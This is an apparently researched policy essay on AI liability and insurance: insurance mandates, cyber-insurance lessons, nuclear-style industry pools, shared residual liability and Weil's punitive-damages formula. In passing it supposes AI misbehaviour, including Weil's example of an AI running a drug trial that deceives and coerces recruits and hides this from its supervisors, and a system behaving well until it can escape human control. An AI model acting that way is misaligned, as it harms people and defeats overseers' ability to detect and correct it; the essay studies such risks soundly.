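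Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophic harm to third parties. Customers can punish a company whose product hurts them, and frequent small accidents soon show up in its costs. A company gets neither warning about a rare disaster that would hurt third parties. Insurers also have more reason to pay attention to such disasters, and industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million receive far more scrutiny than smaller ones. The pollution research he cites fits this pattern. Insurance against small, frequent releases sometimes made firms pollute more, whereas insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks reduced harm.

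Trout was surprised to find that being judgment-proof was not the main problem at the largest developers. He concluded that Alphabet and Microsoft could easily pay $20 billion, while several start-ups could not. His figures date from mid-2025, and the leading start-ups have grown considerably since. But he chose $20 billion because it is about the most that insurers could cover, so a developer that could pay that much might still be unable to pay for a larger disaster.

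### A narrow mandate and a mutual insurer

Trout warns against a law that makes many developers and deployers buy modest policies, with limits of around $100 million, and lets insurers choose what to exclude. Insurers would compete by underpricing these policies, and would wait to learn about the risks from claims. They would also exclude the catastrophes for which he thinks insurance is most useful.

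He would instead require only the few most advanced developers to carry at least about $2 billion each in insurance against specified catastrophes that the insurer could not exclude. He would also bar pure captives, which are insurers that cover only the firm that owns them. A premium paid to a captive stays within the corporate group, and no outsider has money at risk or a reason to inspect the developer's work.

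Since ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell such large policies, Trout wants developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, as nuclear plant operators have done. Its members would share the savings from fewer accidents, could lend it their engineers, and would have a reason to watch one another. As the only insurer of these risks, it could also pay for safety research without a rival benefiting. If the developers couldn't agree to form a mutual, the government could make insurance companies share the risk among themselves.

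A mutual with so few members would be fragile. Suppose five developers each had a 1% chance a year of a $2 billion claim. The mutual could cover its expected claims by collecting $100 million a year in total, but it would need 20 years to save enough for one claim, and the chance of at least one claim in that time is about 63%. At the 6–10% rate that insurers mentioned, it would collect $600 million to $1 billion a year and have enough within two to four years. It would still struggle to pay if the same fault led to claims against several members at once.

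A premium of that size may not change a large developer's behaviour much. At 10%, each developer would pay $200 million a year, so one that halved its risk might save $100 million a year. OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, according to an estimate Trout cites. Inspections and the threat of losing cover would probably have more effect than the discount.

Trout's plan also depends on the liability rule. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California policy, says that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that owes victims nothing has little to insure. Under negligence, a mutual could have a reason to resist higher safety standards. Courts judge carelessness partly by industry practice, so a better practice at one developer could make the others look negligent.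 Trout therefore prefers strict liability.

His narrow mandate would leave out the payments firm and the heating company, which makes sense if the only aim is to reduce harm. But victims of small deployers also need compensation. A broad mandate could provide it even if it made nobody more careful, provided the law stopped insurers from excluding AI.

### The experience of cyber insurance

The American government once hoped that insurers would make computer networks safer. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a 2012 Department of Homeland Security meeting held to help the cyber insurance market grow. Insurers were supposed to use claims to learn which defences worked, then offer discounts to customers who used them.

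The cyber insurance market grew, but insurers never learned to judge and price the risk well. Most companies didn't have to report attacks and kept quiet about them. Attackers changed their methods, so one year's claims were a poor guide to the next year's. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers also struggled to judge each customer's defences. They relied on questionnaires, which can show that a company uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) but can miss old accounts where the company forgot to turn it on. Most insurers based premiums on revenue and industry instead, so a company that improved its security saw little or no reduction in its premium.

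Schwarcz and Wolff add in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that insurers don't always know which defences a customer had when an attack succeeded. The lawyers that insurers provide to oversee investigations sometimes keep that information out of the record, because victims could use it in court. Insurance can therefore help companies limit their liability without reducing the harm.

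Schwarcz and Wolff expect many of the same problems with AI, though not with self-driving cars, whose crashes are hard to hide. When a hacker uses AI to write malicious software, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. Insurers that rely on past claims could also overestimate some risks and underestimate others. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expect failures caused by a lack of ability to become rarer as models improve, but warn that harm from models pursuing goals their users don't share may increase.

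Trout discusses a wider criticism by Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz. They argue that in a competitive market, an insurer that spends money making a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival, which can charge less because it didn't pay for the improvement. They also argue that most of what insurers do about risk merely offsets the carelessness that insurance creates.

That second point hardly applies to the $1 million payments firm. The firm has no safeguards to abandon, so even a modest effort by its insurer would be an improvement.

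Abraham's optimism about the market in his essay with Sharkey is compatible with this criticism, because cyber insurance became a large business that pays for many losses but did little to prevent them.

### Crude premiums and conditions of cover

Trout accepts that insurers will find it hard to price the risk at a particular AI company. He replies that a government agency would face the same difficulty, and that a crude premium can still discourage excessive activity.

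But this works only if the premium follows the risk closely enough. If the insurer based it on revenue, for example, a firm that moved huge sums for small fees would pay too little.

Insurers can also refuse to cover customers that lack a particular precaution. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says nervous cyber insurers helped make multi-factor authentication standard. Trout suggests that AI insurers could demand protection against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an AI system reads. The insurer still has to check that the protection works.

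Trout's review of other insurance markets partly supports his optimism. Insurers have priced rare disasters reasonably well once they knew to look for them, as with nuclear accidents, but did badly with those they had not considered, such as the terrorist attacks of September 2001. However, nuclear plants change slowly, while an AI developer may replace its main model within months. Schwarcz and Wolff are probably right about the ordinary competitive market where small deployers will buy cover. Trout's mutual might do better, but no one has tried it with AI.

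### When victims already have insurance

Insurance also affects which liability rule is best. Many lawyers favour strict liability for AI companies because victims will struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that many victims already have health insurance. Under strict liability, they would pay again, through higher prices, for the company's liability insurance against the same injuries. This would leave them worse off unless the gain in safety exceeded the extra cost. His view may influence courts because he leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.

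Suppose accidents with an AI product cost each customer an average of $100 a year in medical bills, which health insurance pays. Suppose also that nobody can prove a claim against the company under a negligence rule. Under strict liability, the company would pay and raise its price. If victims received 42% of what defendants paid, as in the 2002 survey that Shavell cites, the company would have to pay $238 for victims to receive $100. Even if health insurers recovered the whole $100 and cut their premiums to match, customers would pay $138 more for the same protection. They would be better off only if strict liability prevented more than 58% of the accidents.

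The argument is much weaker for people without such cover. Health insurance doesn't repay retired people who lose their savings to a fraud, or strangers who lose money because of the payments firm's agent, so compensating them wouldn't duplicate cover they already have. They also aren't customers, so they don't pay the higher prices. Lawsuits may be an expensive way to compensate these victims, but without lawsuits they would often get nothing. The passers-by hurt in the boiler explosion are a mixed case, because health insurance might pay their hospital bills but not their lost earnings.

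Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, disputes Geistfeld's conclusion even for insured people. Health insurers don't charge customers more for using risky AI products, so their existing cover gives them no reason to choose safer ones. He would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from AI, whoever was at fault. He would not make AI advisers pay for investments that fall with the market, because such losses affect many people at once and insurers can't spread them. But he would apply strict liability when a system fails to carry out a task correctly, as the payments agent seems to have done.

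### What an insurer would need to see

To reward a careful developer, an insurer needs evidence about that company as well as about AI in general.

| Evidence | What it would tell the insurer | What the insurer can usually get now |
|---|---|---|
| Incident records | How often systems fail and what the failures cost | Its own claims, lawsuits and voluntary reports, which miss many incidents |
| Test results | Whether the system resists misuse and stays within its limits | What the developer shares, with little agreement on which tests matter |
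| Access controls | Who can use or alter the model, and what an agent can reach | Answers to a questionnaire, or monitoring if the customer allows it |
| Changes to the model | Whether the risk has changed since the policy began | Often only what the customer reports when it renews the policy |

Insurers can't simply reuse their cyber questionnaires for AI. In Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026), Erin Kenneally says that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so she has an interest in that conclusion. Some basic controls may still matter. Schwarcz and Wolff cite an IBM study in which 97% of companies whose AI systems were breached lacked access controls for them. That doesn't prove the controls work, because companies without a breach may have lacked them too.

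An insurer can judge some precautions without accident statistics. For example, it can check the payments agent's transfer limit. It would have much more trouble judging whether a developer's training had made the model less likely to fail. Insurers may therefore be most useful at first for judging narrow permissions and similar limits on damage.

A developer has little reason to show an insurer its failed tests if another insurer will cover it based on a questionnaire. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report on their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff think these reports will help insurers as well as regulators. A mandate could go further by requiring developers to give every prospective insurer the same incident records and test results. Insurers would then have less to gain by asking fewer questions than their rivals.

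## Losses larger than one company: industry pools and capped liability

In the scenario where a disaster spreads from one faulty model to hospitals, banks and utilities, the losses come to $300 billion. No company can buy more than about $20 billion of liability insurance, so at least about $280 billion would have to come from the developer's own funds, other developers or the state. The American nuclear power industry has had an arrangement for sharing losses this large since 1957, and some scholars want something similar for AI.

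### Could the largest developers pay?

In an industry scenario described in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, a severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. For comparison, Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion (Friedman, 2025, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*).

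Anthropic's ability to pay is fairly easy to judge, because in October 2026 it published a filing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. At the end of September the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. That would cover losses as large as Hurricane Katrina's, with about $22 billion left over, if lenders still honoured the credit line.

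But Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150–175 billion of computing payments on top of that total. After paying for a loss the size of Hurricane Katrina's, the company could pay the next year's bills only if its customers stayed. A loss the size of Covid's would be more than 100 times what the company had.

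Insurance would add little. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, according to CSIS. Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). Anthropic's IPO filing warns investors that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

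Anthropic's valuation is far larger. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put it at $965 billion in June. A valuation estimates what a company's shares are worth, based mainly on the profits investors expect. Anthropic can turn that value into cash only by selling new shares or borrowing, and both become much harder after a disaster.

Suppose investors value a developer at $900 billion until its model causes $300 billion of harm, after which the business is worth only $200 billion. The company could not raise the missing $100 billion by selling new shares, because the business and the new money together would be worth only as much as it owed the victims, leaving the shares worthless.

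In bankruptcy, the victims would also share the $200 billion with other creditors. If computing suppliers claimed $100 billion for broken contracts and ranked equally with the victims, the victims would collect $150 billion, half of what they were owed. Spending commitments can therefore reduce what victims collect, even if the company owes little under them on the day of the disaster.

A developer owned by a richer group is better able to pay for a large loss, though even Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, could not pay for another pandemic as costly as Covid. Alphabet also earns money from search advertising and YouTube. That income might survive a disaster that ruined the AI business, and Alphabet could then borrow against it. Victims would still have to show that Alphabet or Google was itself liable, which should be easier when Google sells the model under its own name.

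### How nuclear operators share the cost of an accident

Private insurers in the 1950s would not cover commercial nuclear power on their own, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The owner of a commercial reactor must assume all liability to the public for a nuclear accident, an arrangement lawyers call channelling (Congressional Research Service, *Price-Anderson Act*, 2025). If a faulty valve causes the accident, the reactor's owner is liable instead of the valve's manufacturer. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also waive most of its legal defences, which makes its liability close to strict.

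A nuclear reactor's owner has to buy the most liability insurance available, currently $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the large reactors in the country pay the excess, in equal shares per reactor. The pool includes 95 reactors, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Source of money | Most it would pay after one accident |
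|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | $500 million |
| Payments of up to $158 million from each of 95 reactors | $15 billion |
| A 5% surcharge on those payments | $750 million |
| Total | About $16.3 billion |

Reactor owners pay nothing into the pool until an accident happens. They then pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years. The industry's total liability is capped at $16.3 billion. Congress would have to approve any further payment, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

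Insurance for a reactor site costs an average of about $1.5 million a year, or 0.3% of the cover, whereas insurers have mentioned rates of 6–10% for AI catastrophes. Insurers have decades of experience with reactors but almost none with AI catastrophes.

The Act's largest payments followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action for economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, claims and legal costs totaled about $71 million. No accident has exhausted the site insurance, so the industry's system of shared payments remains untested.

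A larger nuclear accident could cost more than the industry pool would cover. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has cost the Japanese public more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion, because each reactor owner would have to contribute three times, once for each reactor involved. Victims would bear the remaining loss of more than $42 billion unless Congress paid.

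### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson call the cap a subsidy that spares the nuclear industry the full cost of its worst accidents. Supporters reply that the Act gives victims a secure source of money at little cost to taxpayers. World Nuclear News' *US nuclear liability premiums adjusted* quotes the American Nuclear Society as saying that it comes "at no cost to the public or the government".

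The payments made so far don't reflect the risk of an accident above the cap. Suppose an accident at one reactor could cost $90 billion, which is $73.7 billion more than the cap. If the chance of such an accident is one in 100,000 a year, the public bears an expected loss of $737,000 a year for that reactor. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is $73,700. The size of the subsidy therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure well.

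It also depends on what would happen without the Act. Under ordinary liability, a reactor owner with $5 billion and no insurance would leave $85 billion of the damage unpaid. Victims do better under Price-Anderson because the pool contains money that this owner never had. But if the owner, or a supplier that shared the blame, could have paid more than $16.3 billion, the cap would protect it at the victims' expense. The industry still regards the limits as a prerequisite for building new reactors, which suggests that it benefits considerably from them.

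The Act is less successful as a deterrent. An owner whose reactor fails pays no more into the pool than other owners do, at most $166 million per reactor including the surcharge, and can keep the rest of its $5 billion. But the owner also loses a valuable reactor, and federal inspectors can shut down a dangerous one. Without these two pressures, a pool like this could make an operator less careful than ordinary liability would.

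### What Trout would copy for AI

Trout wants to make the developers of frontier models strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or whether they involved critical infrastructure or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The developer alone would be liable to third parties, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance.

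Trout argues that without a cap the insurance would be too expensive, and that a cap doesn't weaken deterrence if it is well above what the developer could pay. He suggests that raising the cap much beyond about $200 billion would lead to less AI development rather than safer development. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because less development is the right result if a model's expected harm exceeds its benefits. Trout's better argument is that frontier AI may bring wide benefits that developers are never paid for.

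In the $300 billion disaster, if the developer's liability were $200 billion and fully insured, victims would receive at least twice what they could collect from an uninsured developer worth $100 billion. But with only $20 billion of private insurance available, they could collect at most $120 billion from the insurance and the developer's assets combined. Trout would have the government provide the cover that private insurers cannot.

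He also expects insurers to police AI developers as they police nuclear operators. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool selling nuclear liability cover, sends engineers to inspect plants and make recommendations to the operators. A separate mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's self-regulatory body. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute raised them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

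### Why AI models are not like reactors

Every commercial reactor in the United States needs a federal licence, so the government knows who must contribute. The 95 reactors also resemble one another and stay in one place for decades, so inspectors can apply what they learn at one plant to the next. AI models, by contrast, change so often that an inspection can be out of date before the insurer finishes the report.

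The number of contributors also matters because it affects how much of a loss each one bears. Each reactor's share of a payment from the nuclear pool is about 1%, while five AI developers splitting a loss equally would each pay 20%.

Channelling would also change whose behaviour the law affects. Price-Anderson makes the reactor's operator liable, not its designer. Trout would make the AI developer liable. But when a hospital or utility connects a model to its own equipment, the developer is more like the reactor's designer. If only the developer were liable, the hospital would have less reason to keep a backup system. The law could reduce this problem by letting developers recover part of what they paid from deployers that ignored safety instructions.

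CSIS nevertheless regards Price-Anderson as a better model than the federal terrorism insurance programme, which it says critics see as a subsidy that encourages moral hazard. It describes an AI version with about $500 million of private cover, an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and a federal backstop behind both. A pool of $30 billion would pay a tenth of the losses in the $300 billion disaster. CSIS recommends preparing the programme now but collecting data on AI losses before setting how much each layer pays.

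### Making other developers pay the excess

Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which, if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe it can't fully pay for, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. This resembles making a developer pay what an insolvent user can't, except that the developer's competitors pay. He bases the proposal on state guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers cover claims against one that has failed.

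Each developer would contribute in proportion to the risk it poses. Friedman suggests estimating that risk from the developer's computing power, model size and AI revenue, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation uses formulas to set what banks pay. But these figures reflect a company's size more than its care. A developer that doubled its safety testing would owe as much as before unless the formula counted the testing.

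Suppose there are three frontier developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder has $40 billion and causes $100 billion of harm. The formula rates Cedar twice as risky as Birch.

| Developer | Assets | Riskiness score | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $40 billion | Not needed, since it caused the harm | $40 billion |
| Birch | $150 billion | 1 | $20 billion |
| Cedar | $60 billion | 2 | $40 billion |

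The victims collect the full $100 billion instead of $40 billion. If Cedar had reduced its score to 1, it would have owed $30 billion, so the formula gives it a financial reason to become less risky, as long as the score measures risk accurately.

Alder has no more at stake than before. Suppose it has a 1% chance each year of causing this disaster and could halve that chance by spending $450 million a year on better security. The spending would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year but save Alder only $200 million, so Alder won't do it. Shared liability can make Alder safer only if Birch and Cedar persuade it to act.

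Under Friedman's proposal, the other developers would usually pay only once the responsible developer has exhausted its ability to pay. This at least avoids the weakness of Price-Anderson, under which the owner of the failed reactor keeps most of its money. Friedman would consider having the others pay earlier if, for example, the responsible developer was close to a safety breakthrough or its staff and technology might pass to a less scrupulous company. But if the others paid everything above $10 billion, Alder would save only $50 million a year by halving its risk. He suggests that their payments could be loans that the responsible developer must repay, which would restore some of its incentive to reduce risk.

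### Would rivals watch one another?

Better security at Alder would reduce Birch's expected payments by $100 million a year and Cedar's by $200 million. Together they would gain $300 million, enough to cover the $250 million that Alder needs to make the spending worthwhile. But neither would gain enough to pay for it alone, and each would prefer the other to contribute more. Three companies might reach an agreement, but if nine companies shared the $60 billion excess equally, each would gain only about $33 million, so at least eight would have to contribute.

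Friedman expects developers to respond by agreeing on safety practices and outside audits, forming a mutual, and sharing tools that help keep AI systems under control. Sharing tools seems the most realistic. Birch could give Alder a safety tool that Birch already uses without learning any of Alder's secrets. An audit, however, would open Alder's systems to people its competitors have chosen. Competitors may also exaggerate a danger to delay a model that would take their customers.

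The nuclear industry's effective self-regulation is encouraging, but shared payments for accidents may have contributed little to it. A reactor owner's share of the cost of another owner's accident is fairly small, and Trout attributes the effective self-regulation to peer pressure, the industry's shared dependence on public trust and the constant threat of government action.

Antitrust law could also discourage cooperation. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive the American "rule of reason", under which courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but he would add an exemption to remove any doubt. Agreements to share test results are easy to defend, but an agreement to delay a new model is harder because, although it may prevent a disaster, it also lets the companies keep selling their old models without competition. A regulator could approve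 such delays case by case, though this would bring back some of the slowness that Friedman hopes to avoid.

### New, foreign and open-weight developers

A start-up with $1 billion could go bankrupt because of someone else's mistake. If it had to pay 5% of Alder's $60 billion shortfall, it would owe $3 billion. Exempting start-ups from contributing would prevent this, but the established developers would have to pay $99 billion if the start-up caused the $100 billion disaster, which would give them a strong reason to keep it out of the market.

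Trout worries less about barriers to entry, citing research that suggests the industry will tend towards monopoly anyway. But that would leave fewer companies to share the losses. A compromise would be to require only developers whose models could plausibly cause a catastrophe to join the mutual, and to make those with little money buy cover from it before releasing a model.

Foreign developers are harder to include. An American court could collect from a developer with assets or customers in the country, but one with neither could ignore the bill. If the pool had to pay for harm done with that developer's models, American developers would be insuring a rival they could not inspect. If the pool excluded such harm, its victims would get nothing. Charging American developers would also raise their prices and send some customers to models outside the pool.

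The other members of a pool can watch what a company does before it releases an open-weight model but can do little about how people use the model afterwards. They would therefore have a financial reason to oppose open releases, including those that do more good than harm.

### When one disaster bankrupts the pool

Suppose Alder causes $300 billion of harm instead of $100 billion. Alder pays its $40 billion, leaving $260 billion. Cedar owes $173 billion of this but has only $60 billion. If Birch must also cover what Cedar can't pay, it owes $200 billion, which is more than its $150 billion. All three developers go bankrupt, and the victims collect at most $250 billion. Kornhauser and Revesz's domino effect has bankrupted Cedar and Birch, which may have done nothing wrong.

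The law could limit each developer's liability to its own share. Birch would then pay $87 billion and survive, but the victims would collect only $187 billion. Letting Birch pay in yearly instalments, as Price-Anderson does, would make Birch more likely to survive, though victims would wait longer to be paid.

A pool this small also gives its members little reason to limit the damage from the worst disasters. Cedar loses everything once the harm at Alder reaches $130 billion, so it would gain nothing from a precaution that reduced the possible harm from $300 billion to $150 billion, just as the payments firm gained nothing from its transfer limit.

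The example also assumes that Birch and Cedar keep their value. A disaster at Alder could frighten customers and investors away from the whole industry, so the other developers might lose much of their wealth just when they had to pay. Money from outside the industry would be more dependable. Investors in the catastrophe bonds that AI Frontiers proposes would put up their money in advance, and a separate legal entity would hold it in safe assets until a disaster occurred. That money would still be available if every developer failed. However, bonds and a pool worth a combined $500 billion would cover only about 3% of a loss as large as Covid's.

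## Harm that no one could ever pay for: charging for the risk beforehand

US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so if an AI system killed a million people, the loss would be about $10 trillion. No developer, insurer or industry pool could pay that. A worse disaster might leave no working courts, and human extinction would leave nobody to sue. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 interview with a law professor at Touro University, notes that in almost every US state, damages for a death leave out the value of the victim's life to the victim. Read literally, that rule would put the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero.

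The threat of a lawsuit after such a disaster therefore does little to prevent it. Weil imagines a developer with a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a model that has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Releasing the model is a good bet for the company even though it is a bad one for everyone else. To change the company's decision, the law has to charge for the risk beforehand, while someone can still pay.

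### Damages for a disaster that didn't happen

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes charging for the risk beforehand through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. He would use them when a smaller accident shows that a developer had been risking a much larger one.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces recruits, and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages. Weil told AXRP that perhaps not all of such an award should go to the plaintiffs, which makes sense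 because having to pay deters the developer no matter who receives the money.

The example leaves out the possibility that the drug trial would go well and the developer would pay nothing. If the chance of an accident like this was 10%, a developer facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay only $200 million for a risk with an expected loss of $2 billion. To make the developer bear the whole risk, the court would have to divide the expected loss by the chance of the accident and award $20 billion.

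The formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* can make this correction:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the plaintiff's punitive damages, and N is the expected harm that nobody could pay for. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total payable harm the developer's conduct could be expected to cause. The last fraction equals one if there is only one kind of accident.

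Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so N is $100 million. It also has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does $10 million of harm, which the developer could pay for, so CT is $1 million. If the accident happens, the victims' compensation is ten times CT, so the punitive damages are ten times N, or $1 billion. Before the release, the developer has a 10% chance of owing that amount, so it expects to pay $100 million in punitive damages, which equals N. Weil also suggests measuring CT by the harm the system has actually done. CT would then be $10 million and the punitive damages would fall to $100 million, so the developer would expect to pay only $10 million, a tenth of what it should.

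Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could halve the chance of the catastrophe for $30 million. Without punitive damages, this precaution would save the developer only $5 million, because it can't lose more than it has. Punitive damages would add $50 million to that saving, so the developer would take the precaution.

Some accidents reveal more than others about the larger danger, and EP and EA account for this difference. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of this measure across all payable harms. If halving the chance of the injury also halves the chance of catastrophe, EP is 1. If it reduces the chance of catastrophe by only 10%, EP is 0.2.

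Suppose the model could cause two kinds of $10 million accident, each with a 10% chance. In one, the model deceives its supervisors, with an EP of 1, and in the other it makes a billing error, with an EP of 0.2. The deception would then carry $833 million in punitive damages and the billing error $167 million. The developer still expects to pay $100 million in punitive damages, but most of that comes from the deception, which is more closely related to the catastrophe.

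The formula also removes most of the reward for preventing only the small accidents. If the developer in the first example cut the chance of its accident from 10% to 1% but left the chance of catastrophe unchanged, the award would rise to $10 billion and its expected cost would stay at $100 million. A developer would still benefit if it eliminated payable accidents altogether, because it would then escape the charge, or if it couldn't pay the larger award.

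### A hundred times the compensation

A $1 billion award on $10 million of compensation would probably not survive in an American court. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on $1 million of compensation. The Court declined to set a fixed limit, but said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would satisfy constitutional due process. At nine to one, the developer in the example would owe $90 million after an accident, so it would expect to pay $9 million for a $100 million risk. According to FindLaw's *The Supreme Court's Recent Bombshell Punitive Damages Decision*, Justice Kennedy suggested a still lower ratio when the compensation is substantial. At one to one, the developer would expect to pay $1 million.

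Weil says some precedents support higher ratios. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), the plaintiffs won $10 million on $19,000 of actual damages, a ratio of more than 500 to one. The Supreme Court upheld the award after considering potential as well as actual harm, according to Casemine, a legal research site. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and the *State Farm* opinion refers to potential harm "to the plaintiff". Participants in the drug trial could point to harm they might have suffered themselves, but most of the $1 trillion loss would have fallen on strangers.

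The other legal obstacle is that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. Some developers might already meet that test. Ramakrishnan thinks a company would be inviting punitive damages if it released a dangerous model and then pleaded that it couldn't have reduced the risk. Weil wants punitive damages to apply even to developers that were merely negligent, or that took reasonable care but were strictly liable. He argues that punitive damages are meant to add deterrence where compensation provides too little, and that compensation can fall short even when the developer acted without malice. Polinsky and Shavell made a similar argument about wrongdoers who often escape being sued, but courts did not adopt it.

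Weil doesn't expect courts to adopt his version either. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he explains that judges could not easily confine the change to AI, and that no precedent bases punitive damages on a risk that never materialized. A legislature could limit the rule to AI and announce it in advance, which might answer part of the due process objection. But he told AXRP that when legislatures reform tort law, they almost always make it harder to sue.

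### Asking a jury for a tiny probability

The size of the award depends on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If the jury believed an expert who put that chance at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the award would shrink from $1 billion to $10 million.

Weil suggests estimating the risk from tests of the model. One set would estimate the chance that the model could cause a particular kind of catastrophe, and another the chance that it would do so if it could. If those chances were 5% and 0.2%, the risk would be 1 in 10,000. Adding up the risks from different scenarios gives a minimum, since the testers will miss some scenarios. The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer should have seen it before the release, without raising the figure just because an accident followed.

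Weil points out that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of how large the risk is. A regulator has to make that estimate earlier than a jury would, before anyone has seen how the system fails, and also has to know which precautions to order. This is a good answer to people who prefer regulation because juries would have to guess at the risk.

His other reply is that juries needn't be accurate as long as their errors aren't biased. This works only if the developer can pay the highest awards. Suppose half of juries would award $10 million and half $1.99 billion. The average award is the correct $1 billion, but a developer with $500 million would pay an average of only $255 million.

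A statute could leave less to the jury by setting damages with a formula. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed one that raises damages for each item the accident meets on a checklist of danger signs. Weil finds Hanson's formula arbitrary and objects that many of the signs, such as whether a system improves itself, are matters of degree. He would still welcome a statutory formula whose inputs were easier to estimate.

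### Too few accidents, or too little money

In the worked example, an accident the wrongdoer can pay for is 1,000 times as likely as the catastrophe, so the punitive damages for each accident have to cover a thousandth of the $1 trillion, or $1 billion. If there were only ten such accidents for every catastrophe, the damages for each would have to cover $100 billion. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil accepts that punitive damages are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks at that ratio. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) also accepts that they fail if a disaster is likely to come without warning.

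This gap is serious because the most frightening scenarios may fall into it. If a system behaved well until it could escape human control, nobody would have a reason to sue beforehand. Weil answers that developers only need to expect that an accident small enough to pay for will probably come first. He thinks many systems would show that they are dangerous early, because they have narrow goals or try something ambitious and fail.

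The developer may also be unable to pay the award, just as it could not pay for the harm itself. A start-up with $200 million and a 10% chance of losing it all in a payable accident would expect to pay at most $20 million for the $100 million risk.

Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance, with coverage limits that rise with the model's dangerous capabilities. To solve this problem, the policy would have to cover punitive damages, and some American states forbid insuring against them. The insurer would face a 10% chance of paying $1 billion in punitive damages and $10 million in compensation, so its expected claims would be $101 million. A start-up that could neither afford the premium nor raise enough money to insure itself could not release the model. Weil also wants an insurer involved because it is likely to be more cautious than a developer whose leaders don't believe in catastrophic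 risk.

But insurers are unlikely to sell policies this large at present. Insurance also doesn't solve the problem of disasters without warning. An insurer that expects no payable accidents won't charge for them. On a $10 billion policy, the 1 in 10,000 chance of the catastrophe itself would add only $1 million to the insurer's expected claims, a hundredth of the expected loss to society. The mandate helps if the insurer expects more accidents than the developer does.

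### A fee for every training run

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that occasional lawsuits would make it clear enough to developers what to fix. He suspects some developers would consider hiring good lawyers a safer investment than building good safeguards. He also expects courts to have trouble finding accidents that are related to the larger risks.

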